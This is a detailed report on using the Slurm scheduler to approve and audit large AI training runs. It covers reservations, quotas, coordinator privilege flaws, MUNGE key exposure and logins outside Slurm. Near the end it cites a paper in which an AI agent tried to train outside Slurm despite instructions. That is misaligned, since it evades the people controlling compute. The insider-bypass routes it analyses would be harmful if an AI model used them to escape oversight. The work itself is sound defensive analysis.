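At CERN, each department should have one operator who grants reservations to users who ask. CERN's *Reservations*, last updated in October 2021, shows the operator how to enter a username, start date, duration, number of nodes and partition, using an example of 47 nodes for five days. The instructions include no criteria for accepting or refusing a request, and no step for finding out what the job will compute. Slurm checks whether the nodes are available, and if they aren't, the operator should try a later start. Having one person decide on and enter the reservation is convenient for sharing a machine, but it falls short of the multi-person approval that Forethought recommends for sensitive access.

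NERSC users request a reservation by filling in a form at least a week ahead. Their jobs must have special needs that the normal queue can't meet, such as interactive debugging at large scale or processing data while an experiment is running, and users should request as few resources as they can. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the work needs a reservation and how much it will disturb other users. NERSC says reservations aren't meant to guarantee fast throughput for production runs, so a long training run with no unusual scheduling needs would probably be a poor candidate.

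Two facilities at Argonne National Laboratory apply similar tests. JLSE's *Request a Reservation*, which covers a cluster for testing new hardware, requires applicants to show that they need to run outside the normal queue rules and allows five business days for approval. LCRC's *Reservation Policy* lists urgent deadlines, benchmarks and workshops as typical reasons, and bases the decision on how busy the machine is at the time.

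An AI company could copy the form, the notice period and the named decision-maker. It would have to write its own substantive questions about what model the run will produce, what data it will use, and who has checked the estimate of GPU time. A week's notice seems tolerable for a run planned for months, but much less so for a researcher who wants to try an idea on 300 GPUs tomorrow.

The designers of Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for AI research, planned to run shorter work, such as experiments and fine-tuning, in reservations with fixed start and stop times, and noted that this "needs automation" (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). They assigned long training runs to the ordinary batch queue, where jobs periodically save their state and restart.

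### The cost of idle GPUs

Keeping nodes idle for one person's jobs is expensive. When a site asked for a tier with guaranteed start times, SchedMD engineer Tim Wickberg suggested a special kind of reservation instead. He wrote in *QOS with guaranteed start time* (SchedMD, 2016) that Slurm "generally eschews approaches to resource management that require keeping resources idle", but he thought a reservation at least made it obvious that something unusual was going on.

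Isambard-AI gives a rough price. McIntosh-Smith and his colleagues put its cost at over £300 million, including power and staff, for 5,448 GPUs over five to six years. If every GPU were available all the time, that would come to between £1.05 and £1.26 per GPU-hour. A private company's costs may differ a good deal, but the rate shows the scale for 512 reserved nodes:

| Why the nodes are idle | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
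|---|---|---|
| A crash, with a restart an hour later | 4,096 | £4,300 to £5,100 |
| A crash at night that nobody handles for eight hours | 32,768 | £34,000 to £41,000 |
| Nodes emptying before the start, one day on average | 98,304 | £103,000 to £124,000 |
| A run that finishes five days early | 491,520 | £515,000 to £618,000 |

The third row is there because Slurm won't start a job on a reserved node unless the job can finish before the reservation begins. If two-day jobs had filled those nodes and ended at evenly spread times, each node would be empty for one day on average. Shorter jobs can fill some of that gap. One day is about 5% of a 21-day run but half of a two-day run, so reservations suit long runs much better than short ones.

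Not all of this is due to approval. A 512-node job has to wait for 512 nodes to empty even without a reservation. If the job crashed at night without a reservation, other people's two-day jobs could take its nodes, and the run might wait up to two days to get them all back. The company might well want a reservation for scheduling reasons alone when a run occupies half the cluster.

Public centres such as NERSC and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing facility (OLCF) discourage waste by charging a project for all the time its nodes are reserved, whether or not it uses them. In an example in OLCF's *documents forms*, a project that reserves 100 nodes for 48 hours is charged 4,800 node-hours. Charging deters an insider less, because they may be happy to spend the project's allowance.

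Ending a reservation early saves more, and the `PURGE_COMP` flag does this by deleting a reservation once it has had no jobs for a set time, five minutes by default. That default is too short for a month-long run. If the last queued job crashed at night, the researcher would lose her nodes, and her permission to use them, before morning. A setting of 12 hours would leave time to respond and limit each idle spell to 49,152 GPU-hours. Keeping the next job in the queue should also prevent the deletion.

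At ALCF, another Argonne facility, *machine reservations* advises users whose work fits the normal rules to request a higher place in the queue instead of a reservation, because the scheduler can then fill the machine more efficiently. In Slurm, giving the `run2304` tier a high priority would have much the same effect, but the approval would no longer have start and end dates.

A company could keep the dates without holding any nodes. Slurm can count *licences*, which are named tokens that a site defines, usually to represent copies of commercial software. It can also reserve licences alone. If the company defined 20 licences called `approval`, an operator could enter:

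```
scontrol create reservation ReservationName=run2304 \
    StartTime=2027-01-11T09:00:00 Duration=21-00:00:00 \
    Licenses=approval:1 Flags=ANY_NODES \
    Users=ines Accounts=atlas QOS=run2304
```

With `ANY_NODES`, the researcher's jobs could use any nodes that aren't in another reservation. They would still have to specify `run2304` and meet its access rules, and the tier would still cap their size. This is an unusual use of the feature, so a site should test that Slurm rejects other users' jobs and cancels the researcher's jobs at the end time. The run would also lose its guaranteed nodes, so after every crash the researcher might have to wait for 512 nodes to become free.

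## Project quotas on Meta's 24,000-GPU research clusters

Meta's AI researchers have used Slurm on two clusters that cap each project's GPUs, and have published enough data to estimate how much work it would take to approve each run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyses 11 months of records covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. The larger cluster, RSC-1, had 16,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and handled general AI research, including training some prominent language models. RSC-2 had 8,000 and mainly served computer vision research. Both had eight GPUs per node.

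The failures for which Kokolis and colleagues give dates happened between late 2023 and the summer of 2024, so the data is about two years old. They published the final version of their paper in February 2025 at HPCA, a computer architecture conference.

Meta's biggest training runs have used other clusters. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the generation of GPUs after the A100, and Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, 2026). By October 2026, its Prometheus cluster in Ohio had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, with about a million planned (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, *Inside Prometheus*, 2026). Meta is also developing a five-gigawatt site in Louisiana (Sweezy, *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject*, 2026).

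Kokolis and colleagues refer to MAST, a different program from Slurm, as Meta's production scheduler. The Slurm rules below therefore applied to a busy research environment, and probably not to the training of Meta's largest models.

### The rules on the two clusters

| Rule | Purpose that the researchers give |
|---|---|
| Each group of users has a maximum number of GPUs, which depends on its project's allocation | None directly, though allocations do much to decide which jobs run |
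| A higher-priority job can displace another job only after that job has run for two hours | Even the lowest-priority jobs make some progress |
| A job can last at most seven days | None |
| If a hardware fault ends a job, Slurm requeues it under the same job number | A fully loaded cluster keeps working through failures |

None of these purposes involves approving a particular training run. The quota comes closest, but like the tiers and budgets in the earlier examples, it doesn't restrict which model a project trains. The real decision came earlier, when someone set the allocation, and the paper doesn't describe who did that or what they asked.

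The study was about reliability, and Kokolis and colleagues didn't test whether an insider could exceed a quota, for instance by spreading a run across two projects. They do show that project quotas are workable on a cluster where people submit thousands of jobs a day.

A crowded cluster offers some protection against large unapproved jobs. Both clusters were over 80% busy, and queues grew so quickly that the researchers treated any downtime as a major event. An unapproved 4,096-GPU job would have taken a quarter of RSC-1 and displaced other people's work, so colleagues would probably have asked about it. A 256-GPU job would probably have drawn less attention because it would have been one of many.

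The two-hour rule would also help approved runs. In his notes on the study, *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, Glenn K. Lockwood points out that the rule lets large jobs start without first waiting for much of the cluster to empty. With a similar rule, the company in the earlier examples could collect 512 nodes for a high-priority run in about two hours, instead of reserving them and letting them stand empty for a day on average. The people whose jobs were displaced would lose any work since their last save.

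### How many decisions approvers would face

Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to RSC-1. Jobs of around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of these, or fewer than 72 a day. If two approvers each spent half an hour on every such job, reviewing 72 jobs would take 72 person-hours a day, enough work for nine full-time reviewers.

The true number must have been far lower, because these jobs used only 12% of the GPU resources. On average, about 13,280 of RSC-1's GPUs were busy, and 12% of that is 1,594 GPUs, equivalent to one 4,096-GPU job running for 9.3 hours a day. If 72 jobs had shared those hours, they would have averaged less than eight minutes each.

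Over the 11 months, 9.3 hours a day adds up to about 130 days of training on 4,096 GPUs, enough for six 21-day runs or 65 two-day runs. Reviewing 65 runs, fewer than two a week, would take 65 person-hours at one hour of approvers' time per run. A company could spend much longer than an hour on each review.

Restarts increase the number of jobs without adding training runs. On RSC-1, 24% of jobs ended because the program returned an error, and higher-priority work displaced another 10%. A researcher whose program crashes usually fixes it and resubmits it, so five attempts to train one model would count as five jobs.

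The number of jobs approvers must review depends heavily on the size threshold. Jobs of 256 GPUs or more used over 66% of RSC-1's GPU time, or an average of about 8,800 GPUs at a time. If each of these jobs used exactly 256 GPUs, about 34 would have been running at once. Approvers would then see about 34 jobs a day if each lasted a day, or about 410 if each lasted two hours. A small team might manage 34 a day, but 410 would turn approval into a formality. Over 90% of jobs were smaller than one server and together used less than 10% of the GPU time, so a company could exempt them all at little risk, provided it capped each project's total GPU use.

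### One run, many jobs

Kokolis and colleagues use the term *job run* for all the jobs that belong to one training task, because they had to group those jobs to measure how efficiently a model trained.

Take the `atlas` run from the earlier sections, which needs 4,096 GPUs for 21 days. Under Meta's rules, the seven-day limit would split it into at least three jobs. (This assumes that a job's seven days keep counting when Slurm requeues it. If they start again each time, a job that fails often could stay under one number for much longer.)

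Failures add many more starts. A job stops if any of its nodes fails, so the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of nodes:

```
time between failures = 1 / (nodes × failures per node per day)
```

RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. On 512 nodes, the formula gives 3.3 failures a day, or one every 7.2 hours. The researchers' own figure for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs is around 10 hours. The `atlas` run would therefore have had between 50 and 70 hardware interruptions in 21 days. (The paper also gives 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs. That doesn't fit with 10 hours for jobs four times the size, and the formula gives 29 hours, so it's safer to ignore it.)

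For larger jobs, Kokolis and colleagues had only projections from the same formula, which can be checked against two later papers. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training performance, cites 419 unexpected failures during 54 days of Llama 3 training at Meta. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job of about 32,000 GPUs (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

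| Size of job | Basis | Time between interruptions | Interruptions in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 GPUs, RSC-1 | measured | about 10 hours | 50 |
| 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 | measured | 3.1 hours | 163 |
| 16,384 GPUs | projected from RSC-1 | 1.8 hours | 280 |
| 32,000 GPUs | measured, assuming eight GPUs per server | 2.6 hours | 193 |
| 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues' estimate | 18 minutes | 1,680 |
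| 131,072 GPUs | projected from RSC-1 | 14 minutes | about 2,190 |

The projection for 16,384 GPUs was too pessimistic for Llama 3, which ran on newer chips in a different cluster. The overall pattern has held up better. On RSC-1, 10 hours between interruptions on 4,096 GPUs works out to about 41,000 GPU-hours per interruption. Lee and colleagues report about 47,000 for training on Prometheus, and over 54,000 after later fixes. Clusters have grown faster than this figure has improved, so large runs still restart often.

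Approvers couldn't predict the number of restarts accurately enough to include it in the approval. During the study, RSC-1's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days, partly because of a driver bug and a few nodes with bad network links. At those rates, `atlas` would be interrupted between 27 and 188 times.

### What the approval should attach to

Suppose `atlas` had 50 hardware interruptions. If 78% of its interruptions were related to hardware, as in the 32,000-GPU job, there would be about 14 others, from software bugs, maintenance and the like. The run would have three planned starts and 64 restarts, for a total of 67 starts.

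If someone had to approve every start, they would make only about three decisions a day, but waiting for approval would seriously delay the run. With an average wait of four hours, counting nights and weekends, 64 restarts would add 256 hours, or more than ten days, to a 21-day run. A run on 16,384 GPUs with Llama 3's failure rate would spend more time waiting for approval than training.

A job keeps its number when it is requeued, so attaching the approval to that number would avoid most of that delay. Slurm runs health checks on each node every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, Slurm takes the node out of service and reschedules its jobs without anyone having to resubmit them. About 17 job numbers would still need approval, three because of the seven-day limit and 14 because of the other interruptions.

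Users can reduce the number further. The University of Chicago's *Submitting Batch Jobs (Slurm Examples)* includes a script that requeues the job if the training program exits with code 99. The script saves the model's state in a directory named after the job number, so the restarted job can find it.

But an approval tied to the job number lapses when a legitimate run reaches the seven-day limit. It could also cover a different model, because a requeue keeps the same job number and bypasses the submission script. A job requeued after each of 50 hardware failures would give the researcher 50 chances to switch models.

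Automatic restarts can also harm other people's work. One 1,024-GPU job on RSC-1 failed and requeued 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. Lockwood calls this "a bad interaction between policy and infrastructure". Requiring approval for each start would have stopped the loop early, but so would an alert after, say, five quick failures, without delaying healthy runs.

The approval should therefore attach to the run, as `run2304` does, so that approvers can spend their time on one decision instead of 67.

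The budget has to allow for failures. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically saved their state every hour, so a failure destroyed half an hour of work on average, and restarting took another 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, `atlas` would lose 29 to 42 hours to 50 failures, or 6% to 8% of the run, which is more than the 5% allowance considered earlier. Quirk and colleagues report that jobs on Meta's newer clusters save every 250 seconds and restart in six minutes, which would reduce the loss from 50 failures to about 1.5% of the run. A researcher who asks for 8% while saving every few minutes may be requesting more than the run needs, so approvers should ask how often it saves.

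### Restarts that the scheduler may not see

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job after each failure is impractical. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took up to 10 minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to training.

The solution divides the GPUs into several groups of thousands, each training a copy of the same model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group goes offline. Once repaired, the group copies the latest state from the other groups and rejoins. This cut the stall after a failure to three minutes and raised the effective training time to 80%. Meta can also keep standby GPUs inside the job, so replacing a failed GPU doesn't require a new request to the scheduler.

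This partly helps with approval. If a training run survives most failures as one continuous job, far fewer restarts need an approval to carry over, and a single job comes closer to covering the whole run.

The spare GPUs create a new problem, though, because an insider in charge of the run could use them to train a second model. Quirk and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 racks with 72 GPUs each, and the best of the arrangements they compared kept eight GPUs in every rack as spares. That is 8,192 GPUs, twice as many as the whole `atlas` run, mostly idle inside an approved job. A scheduler that counts only allocated GPUs would record the same total whether or not the spares were being misused. The main run would stall more often as its replacements ran out, but with a failure every half hour or so, the insider's colleagues might well blame the hardware.

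## The 2025 coordinator flaw and the people who can change limits

The limits described so far sometimes have to change, because projects grow, people leave and administrators make mistakes. Slurm lets three levels of staff change them. A flaw that SchedMD fixed in 2025 let people at the lowest level appoint someone to the highest.

### Who can change what

SchedMD's *User Permissions* defines the three levels:

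- A coordinator manages one account. Coordinators can add users and sub-accounts, change limits, and cancel or requeue the account's jobs, but they can't raise job limits above those of the parent account.
- An operator can change anything in the database, create or delete reservations, and appoint more operators.
- An administrator has an operator's powers over the database and can also change anything on a running slurmctld, just as root and SlurmUser can.

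On the company's cluster, the levels work out like this:

| Who | Quotas and budgets | Tiers | Reservations | Submission script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | one account's, up to the parent's limits | perhaps who may use them | none | no |
| Operator | all | all | all | not through Slurm |
| Administrator | all | all | all | not through Slurm |
| SlurmUser | all | all | all | if it can write to the file |
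| Root on slurmctld's machine | all | all | all | yes |

One operator can therefore create a tier, raise a budget and issue a reservation, leaving the submission script as the only control that could block an unapproved run. Operators can also appoint other operators without an administrator's involvement.

### A coordinator's ordinary work

At the University of Massachusetts, the leader of a research group can email the computing staff and ask to become its coordinator, or nominate someone else in the group. UMass' *Managing group resource use* gives the example of a user called dave who tends to grab all the A100 GPUs. The coordinator limits him to two:

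```
sacctmgr modify user where name=dave account=mygroup \
    set MaxTRES=gres/gpu:a100=2
```

The coordinator can later raise or clear the limit.

The guide describes this as a cap on dave's total, but according to SchedMD's manual, `MaxTRES` limits each job separately. *Slurm Account Coordinator*, a similar guide from Brigham Young University, warns about the same confusion with processor cores.

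Letting the person who sets a limit also remove it does little harm at a university, but in the company, coordinators could undo decisions that weren't theirs. If the approvers capped omar at 64 GPUs under `vision`, the project's coordinator could clear the cap and let him use the project's full 512. A coordinator of `research`, the account above `vision`, could raise the project's quota to whatever `research` allows. Users of `atlas` inherit the `run2304` tier, so a coordinator of `atlas` could give a colleague access to it by adding him to the project. The reservation in the earlier example would still keep the colleague out, because it names the researcher.

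SchedMD's rule about the parent account concerns job limits and may not cover tiers. BYU makes every faculty member a coordinator, and those who own hardware grant access to its QOS with `qos+=`, the same command that gives the company's researcher `large`. A company should test whether a coordinator can also grant a tier that the account doesn't have.

A company can avoid most of these problems with the `DisableCoordDBD` setting. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, it stops coordinators from changing accounts, associations and users, and from appointing other coordinators. It applies only to the database, so coordinators should still be able to hold, release and cancel jobs through slurmctld. Administrators would have to take over the small requests that project leaders used to handle, which seems an acceptable burden where limits serve as approvals.

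### How the flaw became public

A mistake in how Slurm's accounting system handled coordinators' permissions could allow a coordinator to promote a user to administrator. The only further detail in the release notes is that a coordinator "could add a user with elevated privileges". Sekou Diakite of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reported the flaw, and Tim Wickberg, SchedMD's chief technology officer, announced the fix on 7 May 2025. Slurm versions 23.11.11, 24.05.8 and 24.11.5 include it.

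SchedMD had told its paying customers about the flaw under embargo on 23 April and offered them a patch. Under its security policy, such embargoes usually last two weeks, as this one did. Companies without a support contract learned of the flaw only when it became public, at the same time as any coordinator who wanted to exploit it.

Companies that install Slurm from a Linux distribution often waited longer for the fix. SUSE (2025) released its fix on 29 May. The flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, is CVE-2025-43904. It didn't appear until 16 January 2026, according to a copy of the record (GCVE, 2026). Many scanners for outdated software rely on CVE entries, so they may have missed the flaw for eight months. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) lists fixed packages for the 22.04 and 24.04 releases, but support for 25.04 ended before it was fixed. Debian's *CVE-2025-43904*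 still marks one old release as vulnerable. For software that enforces approvals, following SchedMD's own announcements is safer than waiting for a distribution or a scanner.

Installing the fix may not be enough. An upgrade normally keeps the existing database, so anyone who had gained administrator rights through the flaw would presumably still have them. A site should therefore also list everyone's privilege level and compare it with the people who are supposed to have one:

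```
sacctmgr show user format=User,AdminLevel
```

### Why a score of 4.2 is misleading here

The CVE record scores the flaw 4.2 out of 10, or "medium". MITRE, the organisation that issued the score, and the Linux company SUSE used the same scoring system, CVSS 3.1, and disagreed widely, as SUSE's *CVE-2025-43904* shows:

| | MITRE | SUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | on the network | on the machine |
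| Difficulty of the attack | high | low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | low | low |
| Effect on confidentiality | low | high |
| Effect on integrity | low | high |
| Effect on availability | none | high |
| Score | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the three effects. The formula gives 7.5 with SUSE's ratings for those effects and MITRE's for everything else. Red Hat's *Bug 2430409 (CVE-2025-43904)* (2026) also rates the flaw high severity. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessment GCVE reproduces, recorded no exploitation and only a "partial" technical impact.

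MITRE's score is easier to justify for a shared research machine. A professor who made a student an administrator could move the group's jobs up the queue or give the group more than its share of GPUs. Other groups would complain, and the staff would restore the limits. The attacker must also already be a coordinator, which rules out most users, though at BYU every faculty member would qualify.

In an AI company, the coordinators would probably be project leaders, who have the most to gain from an unapproved run. If one of them could make an ally an administrator, the ally could create a tier, set its budget and issue a reservation. Slurm would then treat the project's run as an approved one. In CVSS, integrity means protection against unauthorised changes to data, and here the data are the settings that represent approval. Changing only the integrity rating from low to high raises MITRE's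 score to 5.9, which is still medium. A company that sorts its security updates by score could therefore leave this one uninstalled for weeks.

The ally would still have to get past the submission script, since a privilege level in Slurm's database doesn't include write access to files on slurmctld's machine. The script is therefore worth keeping even after setting up tiers and budgets. But someone who can change anything on a running slurmctld may soon get around it.

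### Requiring two people to agree

Slurm has no built-in way to require a second person to approve a change to limits. Neither SchedMD's current `sacctmgr` manual nor its documentation of slurmdbd's settings describes one. `sacctmgr` prompts the person who typed the command to confirm the change, but that person can skip the prompt with the `--immediate` option.

A company can build the rule outside Slurm. It would take operator and administrator rights away from individuals and give them to one service account, which belongs to a program that applies only changes two people have reviewed. `sacctmgr dump` writes a cluster's accounts, users and limits to a text file, and since version 25.05 the file includes tiers. Reviewers could approve edits to that file as programmers approve edits to code, and the program would then load it with:

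```
sacctmgr load approved.cfg declarative
```

The `declarative` option makes the entries in the database match those in the file, with some exceptions that matter here:

- Slurm leaves alone anything that the file doesn't name. If an insider had created a tier called `run9999`, it would survive every load.
- A tier keeps its flags and a user keeps their privilege level if the file omits them. The load wouldn't remove a `Relative` flag that someone had added to `normal`, or demote an administrator.
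- Slurm clears a resource limit that is missing from a listed entry. If an edit accidentally deleted the 256-GPU cap on `normal` and both reviewers overlooked it, the load would remove the cap.
- If a load fails partway, the changes already made stay in place.

The program should therefore also dump the database regularly and raise an alarm if the dump differs from the approved file. This would catch `run9999`, but only after someone had created it.

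Some people can still get around the program. Anyone with root access on slurmdbd's machine can read the database password in slurmdbd.conf and could probably use it to edit limits directly, without `sacctmgr`. Engineers on call will also need emergency rights, since a broken limit at 3 a.m. can stop the whole cluster. The company could issue those rights for a few hours at a time and alert the approvers whenever someone uses them, but during those hours a single person could still start an unapproved run.

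### What Slurm records about a change

When prevention fails, the company depends on evidence. slurmdbd keeps a list of *transactions*, which are changes to accounts, associations and other database records. An auditor can see those since 10 January 2027 with:

```
sacctmgr list transactions Start=01/10/27
```

Each line of the transaction list gives the time, the type of action, the person who made the change (the *actor*), the records it affected and further details. The auditor can filter the list by actor or by account. Administrators don't always know the list exists. Nielsen (2020) asked on a mailing list how to find out when someone had created a user. When another administrator pointed him to the transaction list, he called it a "hidden feature".

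Suppose an operator raises the cap on `normal` at 2 a.m., starts a 2,048-GPU job and restores the cap ten minutes later. Restoring the cap does not stop the job. At 9 a.m. the cap looks correct, but the transaction list should show both changes and the operator's name. If the job is part of a 21-day run, the company can cancel it with about 1% of the training done. A six-hour fine-tuning job would have finished an hour earlier, and the operator may already have copied the model.

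The name is useful only if each person has their own login. If three administrators all work as root, the list can't show which of them made a change.

The list also omits some things an approver would want to know. The submission script and slurm.conf are ordinary files, so the company has to track changes to them separately. `sacctmgr` can list past reservations with their nodes, dates and flags, but not who created them. Slurm does keep a deleted tier in the database, marked as deleted, unless someone deletes it within 24 hours of creating it and no job has run under it. An insider who used `run9999` for a secret run therefore couldn't hide it by deleting the tier afterwards.

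By default, slurmdbd never deletes transactions, but the sample configuration in SchedMD's manual deletes them after 12 months without archiving them. By June 2026, a site that copied those settings would have lost its record of every change made before the coordinator fix, including any promotions made through the flaw.

A privileged insider might also delete transactions on purpose. The command `sacctmgr archive dump` can purge every transaction older than a set age, such as 12 hours, and it keeps no copy unless the user asks for one. This would be a clumsy way to hide one change, because it would also delete years of other records. Someone with the database password could probably remove a single record, which would be much harder to notice.

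The company should therefore keep a copy of the evidence where the cluster's administrators can't alter it. slurmdbd sends its log to the system log by default, and most sites can forward that to another machine. With the `AuditRPCs` flag, slurmdbd logs the address, user and type of every request before processing it, but not the new value of a limit. The `DB_QOS` and `DB_ASSOC` flags log the database queries for tiers and associations, which should include the values. SchedMD notes that most of these flags add messages only if the log level is `verbose` or higher. The default is `info`, so turning on all three could still record very little. The company should change a harmless limit and check that the change appears in the forwarded log.

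## The 2026 authentication flaw and access to the GPU nodes

The transaction list names the right person only if Slurm correctly identified who sent each request. The researcher's limits also depend on this identification, because slurmctld looks them up by her user ID. Similarly, when a GPU node receives a request to start a program, slurmd has to verify that slurmctld authorized it. Slurm uses secret keys for both checks. In February 2026 the maintainer of MUNGE, the program that most sites use for this, announced a flaw that could expose the key.

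### From the login node to the GPUs

SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* explains that every machine in the cluster holds a copy of one secret key. MUNGE uses it to create and check credentials, which are messages that state a user's numeric ID and group ID. The researcher's 512-GPU job goes through these steps:

1. She types `sbatch` on a login node, a shared machine from which people submit jobs. The MUNGE service there creates a credential for her user ID, 50017.
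2. The MUNGE service on slurmctld's machine checks the credential with its own copy of the key. slurmctld then treats the request as hers, runs the submission script and applies her limits.
3. When the job starts, slurmctld issues the signed *job credential* that `srun` carries to slurmd. It lists her user ID, the job, the step, the nodes and an expiry time, and slurmd checks the signature before it launches anything.

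The job credential is separate from the authentication credential because, as SchedMD points out, the user's own `srun`, not slurmctld, sends the request to launch a step. Authentication establishes who is making the request. According to Slurm's guide for plugin programmers, the job credential's signature lets slurmd confirm that slurmctld generated the credential. slurmd doesn't check the approvals file, the tier or the budget, so a valid signature is the only evidence of approval that reaches the node.

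In an early design, slurmctld signed job credentials with a private key that only it held, and the nodes had the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. SchedMD's instructions now use MUNGE for both kinds of credential, so both depend on a shared key, and any machine that can check a credential could also make one. The company has 1,024 compute nodes, a machine each for slurmctld and slurmdbd, and at least one login node. At least 1,027 machines therefore hold the key, and anyone with root access to one of them can read it.

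SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* says that a site can let people submit jobs from their own workstations, but warns that users with root access on those machines could read the authentication keys and "run jobs as root on the cluster". A company that uses Slurm for approvals should accept jobs only from login nodes where researchers don't have root.

Since version 23.11, Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE, auth/slurm. It needs a shared key on the same kinds of machine, so it doesn't reduce the number of copies, but it does make the key easier to change. Since version 24.05, the key file can hold several keys, each with an optional expiry date, and an administrator can introduce a new one with `scontrol reconfigure` instead of restarting the whole cluster at once. SchedMD's administrator guide still describes MUNGE as the default and recommended option.

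### CVE-2026-25506

On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw in versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 that could let someone on a machine running MUNGE obtain key material (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). With that material, an attacker could impersonate any user to Slurm or any other service that relied on MUNGE. Version 0.5.18 fixed the flaw, which a security audit had found. There was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

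The same day, SchedMD's Tim Wickberg told Slurm users in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) to treat the flaw like a local root exploit, which gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. Slurm itself had no bug to fix, but most installations rely on MUNGE to verify users' identities. Sites already using auth/slurm were unaffected.

The 2026 flaw is worse for an approval system than the 2025 coordinator flaw, which only a coordinator could exploit. Every researcher can log in to a machine that runs MUNGE. An insider who could impersonate anyone could pose as an operator to set a new tier or a larger budget, and the transaction list would name the operator.

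The fix was fairly easy to install. Several administrators replied to Wickberg that they had upgraded MUNGE on running clusters without disturbing any jobs. One warned of errors after updating a compute node before the machine running slurmctld, but withdrew the warning when later upgrades went smoothly. Another couldn't build the new version on CentOS 7, which no longer gets updates, until Dunlap supplied a build file.

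The experts disagreed about whether sites should also change the key. Wickberg recommended against it for sites that patched promptly, because the key could not be changed safely while the cluster was running. Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys after patching. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for American researchers, gave the same advice and noted that changing the key meant stopping MUNGE everywhere.

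Wickberg's advice makes sense for a university that patched within a day or two. The company has more reason to follow Dunlap's, since the patch prevents new leaks but doesn't invalidate a key copied in January. Stopping all 8,192 GPUs for an hour would cost £8,600 to £10,300 at Isambard-AI's rate, and more if nodes stood empty while long jobs finished. That is a small expense compared with the risk of continuing to use a key that someone may have copied. The company could also switch to auth/slurm during the stoppage. Wickberg advised against switching as an emergency measure because a site can't safely change authentication methods while jobs are running.

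EGI SVG's *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026), from the security group of a European computing grid, rated the risk critical, partly because someone had developed a working demonstration of an attack. Sites had to patch, mitigate or remove the software by 1 April or risk suspension. Seven weeks is a reasonable limit for a federation of independent centres, but far too long for a company whose controls are aimed at its own staff.

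### The fixes of September 2026

On 2 September SchedMD released three new versions of Slurm with another set of security fixes. Wickberg's announcement listed eight CVE entries. Customers with support contracts had known since 19 August and could ask for patches.

Three of the flaws matter most here:

- An operator could alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database. Operators can already create tiers, budgets and reservations, so the main thing they stood to gain was an administrator's control over a running slurmctld.
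- Slurm's tool for copying files to a job's nodes skipped a credential check in some cases. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could write a file to a place they couldn't normally reach.
- A memory error affected the helper program that starts a user's work on each node. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* says that the error occurred while the helper was running with root permissions.

The University of California, Davis, announced emergency maintenance on three clusters in *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (UC Davis HPC, 2026), posted on 24 August. The staff told users that SchedMD had privately reported flaws that could give people extra privileges. They created a reservation that kept jobs from starting if they would overlap the restart, and warned that they might cancel running jobs once they knew how serious the flaws were.

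The notice helped people with long jobs, but every user also learned from it, nine days before the fix, that the clusters had an unpatched weakness, though not what it was. An AI company with a support contract would do better to request the early patch and install it before the public release. With two-day jobs, it could restart the nodes in stages as jobs ended, and `atlas` would lose little more than it does to an ordinary hardware failure.

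Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) says that Google patched the default system image for its managed clusters on 27 August, six days before SchedMD's release, but customers had to recreate any node created before then to get the patch. Google didn't plan to patch an older family of images. Debian fixed its current stable release but still lists the previous one as vulnerable.

### Work that never passes through Slurm

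Submission checks, tiers, budgets and reservations govern only work submitted to Slurm. If the researcher logs in to a GPU node over SSH and starts training there, slurmctld receives no request, the approval script doesn't run, and the GPU time doesn't count towards any budget. According to SchedMD's administrator guide, Slurm "does not by itself limit access to allocated compute nodes". In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026), Safdar and Saadeldin reported that they needed a script to block training outside Slurm jobs because their AI agent had tried it on a login node despite instructions not to.

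A login check that comes with Slurm usually protects compute nodes. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes this check, a module for PAM, the Linux system that controls who may log in. The module refuses an SSH connection from anyone who has no job running on that node. If the user has a job there, the module places the session inside it, so the job's limits apply and Slurm cleans up the session's processes when the job ends. This also gives Slurm control over parallel programs that start their tasks over SSH.

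Each site has to configure the module itself. CoreWeave, which rents GPU clusters to AI companies, doesn't do this for customers of SUNK, its version of Slurm on Kubernetes. It warns that until customers configure the module, any user with an SSH key can log in to any compute node and start work outside Slurm. SUNK's compute nodes run in containers that lose the login rule at every restart, so customers also need a startup script to restore it.

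The login rule can fail open, letting in people without jobs. In SchedMD's example, the rule begins with a hyphen, which tells PAM to skip the check if the module's file is missing. This prevents a lockout when the file is on a shared disk that hasn't mounted yet. A company could instead keep the module on each node's own disk, leave out the hyphen, and give administrators another way in for emergencies. It should also regularly try to log in from an account with no job, since a refusal is better evidence that the check works than the configuration file is.

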